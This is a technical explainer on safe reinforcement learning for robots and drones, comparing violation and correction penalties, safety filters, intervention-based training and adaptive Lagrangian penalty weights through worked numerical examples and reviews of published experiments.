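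With all three changes, about 0.22% of training steps had a violation, or roughly one every 9 seconds of flight. The researchers attribute the violations to the softened limits, and none occurred in the final tests with the filter on. The training violation rate was almost the same at every correction weight, so the low rate came from the filter and the safe starts. The penalty instead affected how much the policy relied on the filter.

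The comparison does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because only the group with the correction penalty had a filter and safe starting states. Giving both groups the same filter and starting states would make the test fair, but it would leave almost no violations to penalize. The alternative is to stop the filter from controlling the drone in either group and use it only to calculate the correction penalty. The researchers trained agents this way at a weight of 1 but did not include them in the sweep of weights.

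### Fewer interactions, more computing time

Filtering and safe resetting cut the interactions needed to pass a return of 200 by a factor of 2.5. In the comparison of weights, the agent with a correction weight of 10 learned fastest. The fastest agent with standard training, which had a violation penalty of 0.01, needed 1.8 times as many interactions to pass 200.

The same two agents differed far more earlier in training. The one with the correction penalty reached 80% of its final return seven times faster than the other. The two targets were nearly equal, at about 169 and 167, based on the filtered returns in the table. The filtered agent's lead was thus largest at the start, when an unfiltered drone spends much of its time out of control, and shrank as both agents approached their best performance.

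The faster learning can't be credited to the penalty alone. The 2.5-fold saving came from filtering and safe resetting, which were only sometimes combined with the penalty, and the 1.8-fold saving compares agents that differed in all three changes. A filter can also speed up learning on machines very different from a drone. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), an agent plans the path of a drifting car, and a predictive filter adjusts the path's curvature. With the filter, training converged faster and the agent earned more reward. The filter made large adjustments in early episodes and smaller ones later, as the agent's plans improved.

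On the simulated drone, a step with all three changes and a correction weight of 1 took 11.6 milliseconds, compared with 2.3 for a standard step. Reaching a return of 200 therefore took about twice as long, even though it needed fewer steps.

The extra time per step matters less when each step is already slow. For the real flights, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained policies in a more detailed simulator that also ran the drone's internal software. A standard step there took 14.4 milliseconds, and a step with all three changes took 16.4. If the agent still needed 2.5 times fewer steps, it would finish in less than half the time. The saving would matter even more for training on a physical drone, where each step takes a fixed amount of real time as long as the filter can keep up. They say a control barrier function could run much faster than their filter, though it would be harder to design.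 They also found that the advantage in learning speed grew as tasks became more complex and harder to do safely.

### Flights with a real drone

The real Crazyflie had to fly a flat, 2-metre figure-eight twice in 15 seconds. The policy chose the drone's desired tilt 25 times per second, and a conventional onboard controller adjusted the rotors to match. The highest possible return was 375. The researchers trained all the policies in simulation, with random changes to the drone's dynamics and added noise. They made five flights for each penalty setting.

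| Penalty in training | Return in real flights | Jerkiness | Simulated training steps with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, 0 | 263.5 ± 7.7 | 237.3 | 47.7% |
| Violation, 1 | 311.7 ± 4.4 | 143.8 | 14.3% |
| Correction, 0.1 | 314.2 ± 9.7 | 234.8 | 11.9% |
| Correction, 1 | 316.1 ± 1.4 | 199.9 | 6.3% |
| Correction, 10 | 305.5 ± 0.8 | 154.0 | 2.7% |

A correction weight of 1 again gave the highest return, 20% above that of agents with standard training and no penalty, compared with 7% in the first simulation. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues suggest that the gain was larger because the filter for the real drone was more cautious, so a policy trained without it had more to adapt to. The return was only 4.4 points, or 1.4%, higher than with a violation penalty of 1, which also produced the smoothest flights. A violation penalty can therefore prepare a policy quite well for a filter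 that it has never trained with.

Raising the correction weight from 0.1 to 10 lowered training violations from 11.9% to 2.7%, whereas in the first simulation the weight had no effect on them. The filter was less reliable this time because of the noise and random changes, and because it didn't allow for the largest errors in its model. The largest error the researchers measured was 0.127, but they set the filter's allowance at 0.052 because many of the large values were outliers. A policy that proposes fewer unsafe actions gives an unreliable filter fewer chances to fail. The runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 10.9 percentage points at a weight of 0.1 and 3.0 at a weight of 10, so these experiments aren't enough to confirm the effect.

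### No comparison with demonstrations

None of these agents learned from demonstrations. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention that an off-policy algorithm could treat the filter as an expert and store its safe actions, but they used only PPO, without a copying loss, and did not test the idea. Their study shows that a correction penalty can work across a thousandfold range of weights when the reward is dense and a filter controls the drone. It does not show whether the filter's safe actions would have taught the policy to fly without the filter sooner, or with less loss of return.

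### A learned filter with the same kind of penalty

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, first released in April 2026, builds on this work with a method called Dyna-SAuR. The agent learns a model of the machine from data instead of being given a physical one. It uses the model to train a safety filter, then trains a control policy with the filter in place. The model consists of seven neural networks, and the method treats it as unreliable in states where their predictions disagree. The filter steers the machine away from those states and from failures. As new data makes the model reliable in more states, the next version of the filter can be less restrictive.

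The control policy trains with an off-policy algorithm based on TD3, and its reward is

*r* − ‖*a* − *ā*‖

This is a correction penalty with a weight of 1, but it grows in proportion to the correction instead of to its square. The penalty for a correction of 2 is 2 instead of 4, and the penalty for a correction of 0.1 is 0.1 instead of 0.01.

Dyna-SAuR stores each corrected step twice. If the policy proposes 3 and the filter executes 1, the two records are:

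| Used to train | Record |
|---|---|
| The control policy and its critic | (*s*, 3, *r* − 2, *s′*) |
| The model of the machine | (*s*, 1, *r*, *s′*) |

Training the control policy requires the proposed action because the penalty applies to it. If a record paired the penalty with 1, the safe action, it would lower the critic's estimate for that action. Training the model requires the executed action because that action caused the next state. Krasowski and colleagues' combined record has similar entries, but in their method a single critic learns from both. In Dyna-SAuR, the safe action never serves as a demonstration for the policy.

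Dyna-SAuR's developers tested it in simulation, with ten runs on each of two tasks. The first was to drive a cart to a goal without letting the pole on top tip too far, and the second was to make a two-legged robot walk. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the three methods they compared it with. Its return was the highest of the safe methods on the cart task and about equal to the best of them on the walking task, though an algorithm that ignored safety got a higher return on both. The failure counts leave out the initial data, which the developers collected without safety constraints over 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walking robot.

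To measure how much parts of the method contributed, the developers also changed how the filter represents its limits, dropped the term that discourages it from being too restrictive, and simplified the choice of starting states for its training. In a separate test they varied the discount factor. They did not remove the correction penalty or vary its weight, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped the policy learn.

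## How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes, and every step costs 1. The safe route takes 10 steps. The shortcut takes 5, but with probability *p* the robot fails on the way and incurs a violation penalty *P* on top of the cost of its steps. The average returns are:

safe route: −10

shortcut: −5 − *pP*

The safe route is better only if *pP* is more than 5, so a rarer failure needs a larger penalty to make the agent avoid it. The penalty has to exceed 50 if one attempt in ten fails, and 500 if one in a hundred fails.

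Rare failures with large penalties are also harder to learn from. A penalty of 100 at a failure rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 1,000 at a rate of 0.01 both give *pP* = 10, so in each case the shortcut earns −15 on average, 5 less than the safe route. But the standard deviation of its return is *P*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is 30 in the first case and about 99.5 in the second. The standard error of an average over *n* attempts is the standard deviation divided by √*n*, so reducing it to 5, the size of the gap, takes 36 attempts in the first case and 396 in the second. With only 36 attempts in the second case, the agent has a 70% chance of seeing no failures, and the shortcut then appears to be 5 better than the safe route.

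### The Minmax penalty

In *ROSARL* (2023), Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues looked for a violation penalty that would be large enough whatever the task rewards were. They considered problems in which each episode ends when the agent reaches one of several end states, some of them unsafe. They call a policy safe if it minimizes the probability of ending in an unsafe state from every starting state. That probability may still be above zero, because some failures are unavoidable.

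Their formula uses two properties of the environment:

- The diameter, *D*, is the largest expected number of steps to an end state, over all starting states and all policies that are certain to reach one eventually.
- The controllability, *C*, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. For any two policies, find the state where their probabilities of ending safely differ most. *C* is the smallest such difference over all pairs of policies.

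If task rewards lie between *R*ₘᵢₙ and *R*ₘₐₓ, the reward for entering an unsafe state, which they call the Minmax penalty, is

min{*R*ₘᵢₙ, (*R*ₘᵢₙ − *R*ₘₐₓ)*D*/*C*}

By choosing a less safe policy, an agent can gain at most the reward range times the diameter in task reward. That choice raises the risk of failure by at least the controllability. If the penalty for failure is the first quantity divided by the second, the expected loss from the added risk is at least as large as the possible gain.

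In the shortcut example, the lowest reward is −1 and the highest is 0, counting the reward of 0 after an episode ends. The diameter is 10 and the controllability is *p*, so the formula gives a penalty of −10/*p*, which is −100 at a failure rate of 0.1 and −1,000 at a rate of 0.01. These penalties are twice as large as this task requires, to allow for other tasks in the same environment. If each step on the shortcut had a reward of 0 and each step on the safe route still had a reward of −1, the safe route's total reward would be 10 lower than the shortcut's instead of 5 lower, and the penalty would have to exceed 10/*p*.

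Nangue Tasse and colleagues present a theorem that, for any task rewards, a penalty larger than the Minmax penalty makes the optimal policy safe and a smaller one makes it unsafe. The claim about smaller penalties is too strong. With a failure rate of 0.1 and a penalty of 75, below the Minmax penalty of 100, the shortcut earns −12.5 and the safe route is still optimal.

One of their own results also conflicts with the second part. They calculated optimal policies for a problem with four states, using a parameter to control how random the outcomes were. When the agent's choice had almost no effect on the outcome, a smaller penalty based only on controllability still gave safe policies. A penalty based only on the diameter was the worst choice overall. The Minmax penalty is therefore better understood as one that is always large enough than as the smallest that works.

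The definition of controllability also needs to exclude pairs of routes that have the same probability of ending safely. Otherwise, two equally harmless routes to the same goal make *C* zero and the penalty infinite. The paper's statement that *C* is 1 in an environment without randomness makes sense only with this exclusion.

### Estimating the penalty during training

Calculating *D* and *C* exactly would require information about every policy, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues estimate the penalty from the critic. Their algorithm keeps track of the lowest and highest rewards the agent has received and the lowest and highest values the critic has given any visited state. It then sets the penalty to

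min(*R*ₘᵢₙ, *V*ₘᵢₙ − *V*ₘₐₓ)

and uses this number as the reward whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. If the critic's values have ranged from −1 to 1, for example, the penalty is −2.

The formula uses the difference between the two values in place of the reward range times the diameter. It leaves out controllability, in effect assuming that *C* is 1. In a random environment, the penalty is meant to compensate by growing, because each accident lowers the critic's estimates for nearby states. If the lowest value falls from −1 to −1.5, the penalty becomes −2.5.

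This procedure needs no model of the environment and works with any algorithm that estimates values. Its weakness is that it keeps the most extreme values ever seen, so the penalty can grow but never shrink. A single badly wrong estimate early in training would affect the penalty until the end.

The first test was a small grid in which an agent had to reach a goal without entering lava. The reward was -0.1 for each step and 1 for reaching the goal. On a quarter of steps, a random action replaced the agent's choice. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained the agent with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 70 runs. The estimated penalty gave a good balance between failures and learning time. They also varied the share of random actions from 0 to one half. More randomness led to a larger penalty, as intended, but failures still became more common because the agent started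 next to the lava.

They then tested the method in a simulation where a robot drives to a goal among hazards and the episode ends if it touches one. They trained standard TRPO with a reward of −1 for a collision and TRPO with the estimated penalty, using ten runs of each. They also trained constrained policy optimization and a version of TRPO that adjusts the weight of a safety cost as it learns. The three methods without the estimated penalty earned high returns but still collided often. The estimated penalty greatly reduced collisions, and the robot still reached its goals, though its return was lower.

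This result shows that a penalty of −1 was too small for TRPO. A larger fixed penalty might also have worked, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues did not try one on this task. When a collision no longer ended the episode, the estimated penalty still led to fewer violations than the other methods, but the robot had trouble earning reward. The theory doesn't cover that case, in which the agent can receive the penalty many times in one episode.

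### Whether too large a penalty slows learning

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that too large a penalty lengthens training. Their main evidence comes from the lava grid, where they compared fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties produced unsafe policies, and with large ones the policy took more steps to converge.

Part of that increase may come from counting steps instead of episodes. Safe policies often take longer routes, and unsafe ones end episodes early. In the shortcut example, an agent that needs 100 episodes takes 1,000 steps if it follows the safe route and 500 if it follows the shortcut.

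A larger penalty can also make the choice between the routes easier. At a failure rate of 0.1, raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 increases the standard deviation of the shortcut's return from 30 to 300, but it widens the gap between the routes' average returns from 5 to 95. The number of attempts needed to bring the standard error down to the size of the gap falls from 36 to about 10.

A large penalty does the most harm when the agent has to compare equally risky options. Suppose one shortcut takes 5 steps, another takes 6, and each fails a tenth of the time. Their average returns differ by 1 whatever the penalty. To estimate each average with a standard error of 1, the agent needs 900 attempts at each shortcut if the penalty is 100, and 90,000 if it is 1,000.

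| Comparison, at a failure rate of 0.1 | Gap with penalty of 100 | Attempts needed | Gap with penalty of 1,000 | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut or safe route | 5 | 36 | 95 | 10 |
| Shortcut of 5 steps or 6 steps | 1 | 900 | 1 | 90,000 |

Once it has rejected both shortcuts, an agent with a completely safe route can ignore the second kind of comparison, but an agent on the slippery grid can't, because it starts beside the lava and any move may go wrong. This could be why larger penalties slowed learning there, although the experiment did not separate the effect of noise from that of longer episodes. The claim is plausible where some risk is unavoidable, but it isn't a general rule.

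### Ending the episode at an intervention

In some training set-ups, even a tiny penalty is enough in principle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* describes one called SAILR, in which the agent is penalized when a backup policy takes over because the agent proposed an action that is too risky. The backup policy might, for example, brake a robot to a stop.

To measure risk, SAILR uses a safety critic, *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*). It estimates the chance of a later violation if the agent takes action *a* and the backup policy controls the system from then on, with later violations counting for less. If *b* is the backup policy's action, the backup takes over when

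*Q*ᶜ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᶜ(*s*, *b*) > η

where η is a threshold. The rule compares the two risks instead of setting a limit on the first. In a state where the backup policy would probably fail as well, taking over would achieve little, so the agent keeps control unless its action is clearly worse.

After a takeover, the real system continues under the backup policy, but the agent's training episode ends. The episode's last record contains the risky action the agent proposed and a fixed negative reward. The agent therefore receives the penalty and also loses all the reward it could have collected later.

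The SAILR paper proves that any negative reward for interventions makes every optimal policy avoid them, provided that task rewards are never negative and that whenever one action would cause an intervention, another available action would not. The agent can then always replace an action that would earn a negative reward and end the episode with an allowed one that earns zero or more. Penalties of 0.01 and 100 therefore both make the optimal policies avoid interventions.

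The shortcut example shows why the first condition is needed. Each step carries a penalty of 1, so the safe route carries a total penalty of 10. If proposing the shortcut ended the episode with a penalty of only 1, the agent would prefer that to walking the safe route and would learn to cause interventions deliberately. To prevent this, the penalty for proposing the shortcut would have to exceed 10.

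The second condition fails if an intervention comes too late for any action to avoid it. The developers give an example in which the agent can choose a path that earns nothing, or one that earns 1 immediately but leads to an unavoidable intervention *T* steps later. With a penalty of size *K*, the second path is worth

1 − γ*ᵀK*

so the agent avoids it only if *K* is more than 1/γ*ᵀ*. With a discount factor of 0.9, this is about 1.1 for an intervention one step later, 2.9 for one 10 steps later and 194 for one 50 steps later. No single penalty is large enough for every delay, and the developers point out that very large ones make estimates of the return noisy.

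They also give guarantees for a policy that is only close to optimal. Let ε be how far its return falls short of the best possible in the modified problem, where interventions end the episode. Then removing the backup policy raises the risk of a violation by at most

ε/*K*

With an ε of 0.1, the limit is 1 for a penalty of 0.1, 0.1 for a penalty of 1, and 0.01 for a penalty of 10. A limit of 1 rules nothing out, because no probability exceeds 1. So although a tiny penalty makes the perfect policy safe, a larger one gives more protection against imperfect learning. The benefit may be smaller than these limits imply, because a larger penalty can make learning harder and so increase ε.

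A second guarantee limits how much return the policy gives up compared with any other policy one might choose, such as the best safe one:

(*K* + 1/(1 − γ)) × *q* + ε

Here *q* is the probability that the other policy would cause an intervention, with later interventions counting for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the term 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so raising the penalty from 1 to 10 only increases the number in brackets from 101 to 110. A backup policy that takes over too readily would usually reduce return more than a moderately large penalty would.

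With the backup in place, the guarantee of safety is an upper bound on the probability of failure. For the thresholds η used in the experiments, that bound includes a term of at least η/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The SAILR experiments on a simulated running robot used a threshold of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the term 20. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative for that task, and the evidence for safety comes from the experiments.

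### What counts as convergence

The running robot, called the half-cheetah, earned reward for forward speed and had to keep one part of its body between two heights. The SAILR experiments used PPO, an intervention penalty of 0.1 and eight runs for each method. They compared a takeover rule that predicted the robot's height one step ahead with one that planned 16 steps ahead.

The policy trained with the one-step rule committed no violations during training but was consistently unsafe once the rule was removed. The developers think this happened because the rule sometimes intervened only when no other action could help, which breaks the second condition. Policies trained with the 16-step planner were consistently safe on their own. The penalty was the same in both cases, so its size can't explain the difference.

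Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slow convergence, counting the steps until the policy converged. The earlier half-cheetah result, that larger penalties made the robot's policy safer but lowered its return, concerns the deployed policy. Both findings can be true because an agent may stop failing long before it has learned to earn a high return.

In the shortcut example, suppose the shortcut fails once in 1,000 attempts and the penalty is 1,000. Its average return is then −6, so the agent should still take it. Suppose also that the agent starts with estimates of −5 for the shortcut and −10 for the safe route, and moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result. The first failure gives a return of −1,005 and lowers the shortcut's estimate to −105, so the agent immediately switches to the safe route.

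The agent takes much longer to return to the better route. It needs 29 attempts without a failure before its estimate for the shortcut rises above −10. If it chooses a route at random in a tenth of episodes, it tries the shortcut in one episode out of 20, so this takes about 580 episodes. With a penalty of 100, the first failure lowers the estimate to −15, and the agent needs 7 such attempts, or about 140 episodes. A penalty of 40 would lower the estimate only to −9, so the agent would keep using the shortcut.

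The agents with the two larger penalties learn faster than the one with a penalty of 40 when learning speed is measured by the number of failures, but the agent with the largest penalty learns slowest when it is measured by return. Anyone making a claim about how a penalty affects learning speed therefore needs to specify which measure they used.

### Violation penalties of 1 and 1,000

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (June 2026), Yun, Li and Azizan trained SAC agents without a filter and subtracted either 1 or 1,000 from the reward for each step that left the system in an unsafe state. These agents served as baselines for their own method, which uses a learned backup policy to calculate a safe set, projects each action onto that set, and differentiates through the projection.

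In both tasks, the target path is designed to leave the safe area. A simulated vehicle has to follow a wave that extends 2.5 metres to either side, while staying within 1.8 metres of the centre. A simulated drone has to fly a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a 3-metre ceiling. Yun and colleagues trained each method ten times and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes. The tracking error below is an average over the middle half of the runs, with a 95% confidence interval.

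| Task and method | Episodes without a violation | Tracking error (metres) | Largest violation (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 (0.34 to 0.96) | 8.12 |
| Vehicle, penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 (0.99 to 1.25) | 0 |
| Vehicle, projection method | 100% | 0.53 (0.52 to 0.54) | 0 |
| Drone, penalty of 1 | 47.3% | 1.00 (0.72 to 1.36) | 0.62 |
| Drone, penalty of 1,000 | 99.9% | 1.14 (1.02 to 1.48) | 0.004 |
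| Drone, projection method | 100% | 0.59 (0.54 to 0.67) | 0 |

The vehicle's reward function explains why a penalty of 1 failed. The agent loses 50(*e*/1.8)² per step for a sideways error of *e* metres. At the peak of the wave, a vehicle at the limit is 0.7 metres from the path and loses about 7.6 per step, while the penalty for leaving the lane is only 1. Considering sideways error alone, the agent gains by breaking the limit whenever the path is more than about 25 centimetres outside it.

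On the drone task, the same penalty is larger relative to the reward. When the path is half a metre above the ceiling, staying at the ceiling reduces the reward by 0.5 per step through height error, less than the penalty. Errors in speed and tilt also reduce the reward, so the agent may still gain by crossing the ceiling. The larger relative penalty is consistent with the drone having far more safe episodes than the vehicle at a penalty of 1.

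A penalty of 1,000 is about 130 times the cost of stopping at the vehicle's limit. It eliminated violations in the tests, but the vehicle stayed much further from the path than safety required, since the projection method also had no violations and tracked the path twice as closely. The gap can't be attributed to the penalty's size alone, because the projection method also used a model of the vehicle. Yun and colleagues tried no penalty between 1 and 1,000, so a moderate one might have been both safe and more accurate. On the drone task, the larger penalty made the drone much safer without a clear loss of accuracy, since the confidence intervals for the two penalties overlap.

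Training succeeded with a penalty of 1,000 in the later drone study, whereas standard training on the figure-eight drone failed at any violation penalty above 1. The figure-eight agents started from random parameters and broke limits on most steps. The agents in the later study started from a policy that could already fly the loop, which may have made the large penalty easier to handle.

Even 10,000 test episodes without a violation don't rule out rare failures. If the episodes were independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. Training gives even less information about such failures, because the vehicle trained for only a million steps, or 2,500 episodes of 400 steps. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 episodes would have only a 22% chance of appearing in that time, and until it does, the agent learns nothing from the penalty, however large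 the penalty is.

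## Penalty weights that adjust during training

A designer who sets a fixed violation penalty has to guess how it will compare with the task reward. The designer can instead set a limit on acceptable harm and let the algorithm find the penalty. The usual method raises the penalty weight while the agent breaks the limit and lowers it while the agent stays within the limit. But the weight reacts late, so the agent can swing between breaking the limit and being far too cautious.

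### Maximizing reward under a cost limit

The method uses a second score alongside the reward. At each step the environment also returns a cost *c*, for example 1 if a robot touches a hazard and 0 otherwise. If *J* is the policy's expected return, *J*ᶜ its expected total cost per episode and *d* the limit, the problem is to

maximize *J* subject to *J*ᶜ ≤ *d*

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy can meet a limit of 25 with a cost of 50 in half its episodes and zero in the other half.

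To solve the problem with ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer combines the two scores into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

*L* = *J* − λ(*J*ᶜ − *d*)

The weight λ, called the Lagrange multiplier, can't be negative. Training adjusts the policy to raise *L* and adjusts λ to lower it. If a policy breaks the limit, the bracket is positive, and a large enough λ makes *L* arbitrarily low. If the policy stays below the limit, the bracket is negative, and *L* is lowest when λ is 0, which leaves only the return. The policy with the highest *L* when λ is chosen to minimise it is therefore the policy with the highest return within the limit.

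For a given λ, the limit *d* only adds a constant to *L*, so improving the policy amounts to training on *r* − λ*c*. This is a violation penalty whose size can change. The slope of *L* with respect to λ is −(*J*ᶜ − *d*), and a step of size η down that slope gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(*J*ᶜ − *d*))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the multiplier as a learned price of breaking the constraint.

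In the earlier choice between a 10-step safe route and a 5-step shortcut, suppose the shortcut fails a tenth of the time and the limit is 0.05 failures per episode. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut in half of all episodes, for an average task return of −7.5. No fixed penalty makes that policy the only best one. If the penalty is below 50, the agent does best by always taking the shortcut, and if it is above 50, by never taking it. At exactly 50, every mixture is equally good. An adjustable weight would keep crossing 50, so the agent would alternate between the routes. Its average failure rate could meet the limit even though half of its policies exceeded it.

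*ReLOAD* (2023) explains that this gap is general. Standard theory guarantees only that behaviour averaged over all of training converges to the solution, not that the last policy does, and the last policy is usually the one a designer would deploy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports a test in which a standard method oscillated and, as a result, its last policy violated its constraint.

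### A weight that reacts late

Suppose the cost limit is 25, the weight's step size is 0.05, and the policy's cost is 65. The cost is 40 above the limit, so each update raises the weight by 2. Because the policy changes gradually, its cost stays at 65 for five updates before falling to 5. It is then 20 below the limit, so each update lowers the weight by 1.

| Updates | Cost | Change in weight per update | Weight at the end |
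|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 65 | +2 | 10 |
| 6 to 15 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

If a weight of 4 is enough to keep the cost at the limit, the algorithm reaches it at the second update and then overshoots. After the cost falls, the weight takes six more updates to return to 4, and until then the agent avoids hazards more than the limit requires. The weight then keeps falling to 0. With no penalty, the agent can return to its old behaviour, and the cycle starts again.

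The average cost over the 15 updates is (5 × 65 + 10 × 5)/15 = 25. This equals the limit because the weight ends where it began, so the excesses and shortfalls cancel. An experimenter who looked only at the average would conclude that the agent met the limit exactly, although it broke the limit in a third of the updates and was overcautious in the rest.

The agent also learns the task more slowly during the overcautious period. Many implementations divide the combined objective by 1 + λ, because a large penalty weight would otherwise cause large, destabilizing changes to the policy. This reduces the reward's weight in the update to 1/(1 + λ), which is 20% when λ is 4 and 9% when λ is 10.

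A smaller step size doesn't remove the delay. In the simplest mathematical model, the cost falls at a rate proportional to how far the weight is above the level it needs, and the weight rises at a rate proportional to the excess cost. The two therefore oscillate like a mass on a spring. The weight peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, just as the cost falls back through the limit. If the swing starts with the cost at its limit and the weight too low, quadrupling the step size η halves both the length of a cycle and the size of the swing in cost. Real training also has some damping, which can make the swings die out. *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for the widely used software library OmniSafe, warns that a large step size or starting weight can lead to low reward, and a small one to violations.

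### Adding proportional and derivative control

Control engineers have long had a remedy for this kind of oscillation, and Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied it to the multiplier. They noted that the ordinary update is a form of integral control, which reacts to the sum of past errors. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller also reacts to the present error and to its rate of change:

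λ = max(0, *k*₁*e* + *k*₂*E* + *k*₃*D*)

Here *e* is the current excess, *J*ᶜ − *d*, and *E* is the running sum of excesses, which can't fall below 0. *D* is the rise in cost since the last update, or 0 if the cost fell. Setting *k*₁ and *k*₃ to 0 gives the ordinary method, with *k*₂ as the step size.

In the example, suppose *k*₂ is 0.05, *k*₁ is 0.1 and *k*₃ is 0. The first update sets the weight to 4 + 2 = 6 instead of 2, so the penalty pushes the policy harder from the start. By the fifth update the weight is 14. When the cost falls to 5, the proportional term changes from 4 to −2 and the weight drops immediately to 7, whereas the ordinary update would only lower it from 10 to 9. With a positive *k*₃, the derivative term can act even earlier, because a rise in cost from 5 to 15 adds 10*k*₃ to the weight while the cost is still under the limit.

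Stooke and colleagues tested the controller with PPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots travel to goals among hazards. With the ordinary update, they saw oscillation or slow-settling overshoot in most of the environments. On a task with a four-legged robot, raising the step size reduced the oscillations and eventually removed them, but returns fell. On another task, a step size of 0.1 made the weight swing from one extreme to the other between updates, while proportional control with a step size of 0.001 kept it fairly steady and let the agent keep learning from the reward. Proportional control reduced total violations at every step size below 0.1 on all four tasks where they made the comparison. Each result was an average of only four runs.

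Stooke and colleagues also addressed two problems that any changing penalty has. A single critic trained on *r* − λ*c* would be out of date whenever λ changed, so they trained separate critics for reward and cost. The required weight also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 makes it 10 times as large, so settings tuned on one task may fail on another. They therefore scaled the cost's gradient to the same length as the reward's, which gives the two equal influence when λ is 1. Learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied the rewards by 0.1, 1 or 10.

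### How well the remedy has held up

PID control had mixed results in later tests. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary method, even after considerable tuning, and no Lagrangian method converged on its robot arm task. In the 2023 test where the ordinary method's last policy violated the constraint, PID control removed the oscillation but settled on a policy far from the best one.

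The most extensive comparison is by Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO on four navigation tasks, and later on four tasks in which a robot must run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. On each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed weights between 0.1 and 10, with ten runs per weight. They then took the weight at which the smoothed cost curve crossed the limit as the best fixed weight, and compared it with the ordinary update and a proportional-integral controller.

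The best fixed weight differed from task to task, and results varied widely between runs with the same weight. Adjusting the weight during training worked at least as well as the best fixed weight on the navigation tasks. At a limit of 25, it performed about the same on two of them and better on the other two. Spoor and colleagues attribute the gains to the very different way learning proceeds when the weight can change.

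These are the averages over the last 5% of training on the running tasks, under the same limit. The ranges cover the two methods that adjust the penalty weight.

| Running task | Return, fixed weight | Cost, fixed weight | Return, adjusted weight | Cost, adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 | 6 | 1,444 to 1,683 | 25 to 27 |
| Walker | 2,669 | 3 | 3,128 to 3,132 | 23 to 30 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,862 | 5 | 2,746 to 2,965 | 17 to 22 |
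| Ant | −2,602 | 1 | 3,332 to 3,387 | 19 to 28 |

Agents trained with the fixed weights were too cautious, incurring about a quarter of the permitted cost or less. At a limit of 400, however, they exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. So even a search over 25 weights did not reliably find one that met a given limit, while agents trained with adjusted weights usually came close to it. The negative return on the ant task has a standard deviation of 6,697, so a few very bad runs may explain it.

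Three of the eight adjusted averages in the table are above 25. Spoor and colleagues point out that individual runs can break the limit even when the average meets it, and they ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Spoor and colleagues found that the penalty weight often oscillated under the ordinary update. A PID controller smoothed the weight but did not consistently perform better, and they concluded that PID control moves the tuning problem elsewhere instead of solving it. Their evidence is limited because they tested only one setting of the controller, with *k*₁ and *k*₂ both at 0.0001 and no derivative term. Stooke and colleagues had used 0.25 and 1 for *k*₁. By the published formulas, an excess of 40 raises the weight by 1.4 under Spoor and colleagues' ordinary update, which had a step size of 0.035, but adds only 0.004 to their controller's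 integral term. The controller may therefore have smoothed the weight largely because it responded slowly.

Two studies from October 2026 found further limits. *LOCU* (2026) reports that, with several constraints at once, PID control kept costs fairly steady at their limits only in a narrow range of settings, such as a *k*₂ of 0.001. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (2026) examines tasks whose conditions change slowly and rhythmically. If the rhythm suits the weight's own cycle, the oscillations grow, as a child on a swing goes higher by moving at the right moments. In the worst-affected range, PID control recovered only a fifth to a quarter of the performance the ordinary method lost.

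*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that estimates the combined effect of everything disturbing the cost and compensates for it. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of its formula. Its experiments showed less oscillation, but all were simulations.

### Constraining violations that the filter prevented

A penalty weight that responds to actual violations is useless if a perfect filter blocks every unsafe action, as is a fixed violation penalty. No violations occur, so with any positive limit on violations, the weight falls to 0 and stays there.

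S-3PO, the method introduced in *Learn With Imagination*, keeps the filter on during training but constrains the violations that would have occurred without it. A simulator computes what the developers call the imaginary cost from the safety index φ:

Δφ = φ after the proposed action − φ after the safe action

Suppose the policy proposes 3 and the filter executes 1, bringing the index to 0. If executing 3 would have brought it to 0.5, the imaginary cost is 0.5. In a less dangerous state, the imaginary cost of the same proposal might be only 0.02. A squared correction penalty would be 4*w* in both states, because the correction is 2 each time. Similarly, the developers object to constant penalties because these don't reflect how unsafe the proposal was.

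Also unlike a correction penalty, the imaginary cost never enters the reward. Instead, the algorithm requires the expected value of the largest imaginary cost in an episode to be 0 or less. To estimate this maximum with an ordinary critic, the algorithm converts it into a sum by counting, at each step, only the amount by which the imaginary cost exceeds the previous maximum. Imaginary costs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 count as 0.2, 0.3 and 0, which add up to 0.5. The algorithm also adds the maximum so far to the state, so that the critic can estimate how much a new violation would add.

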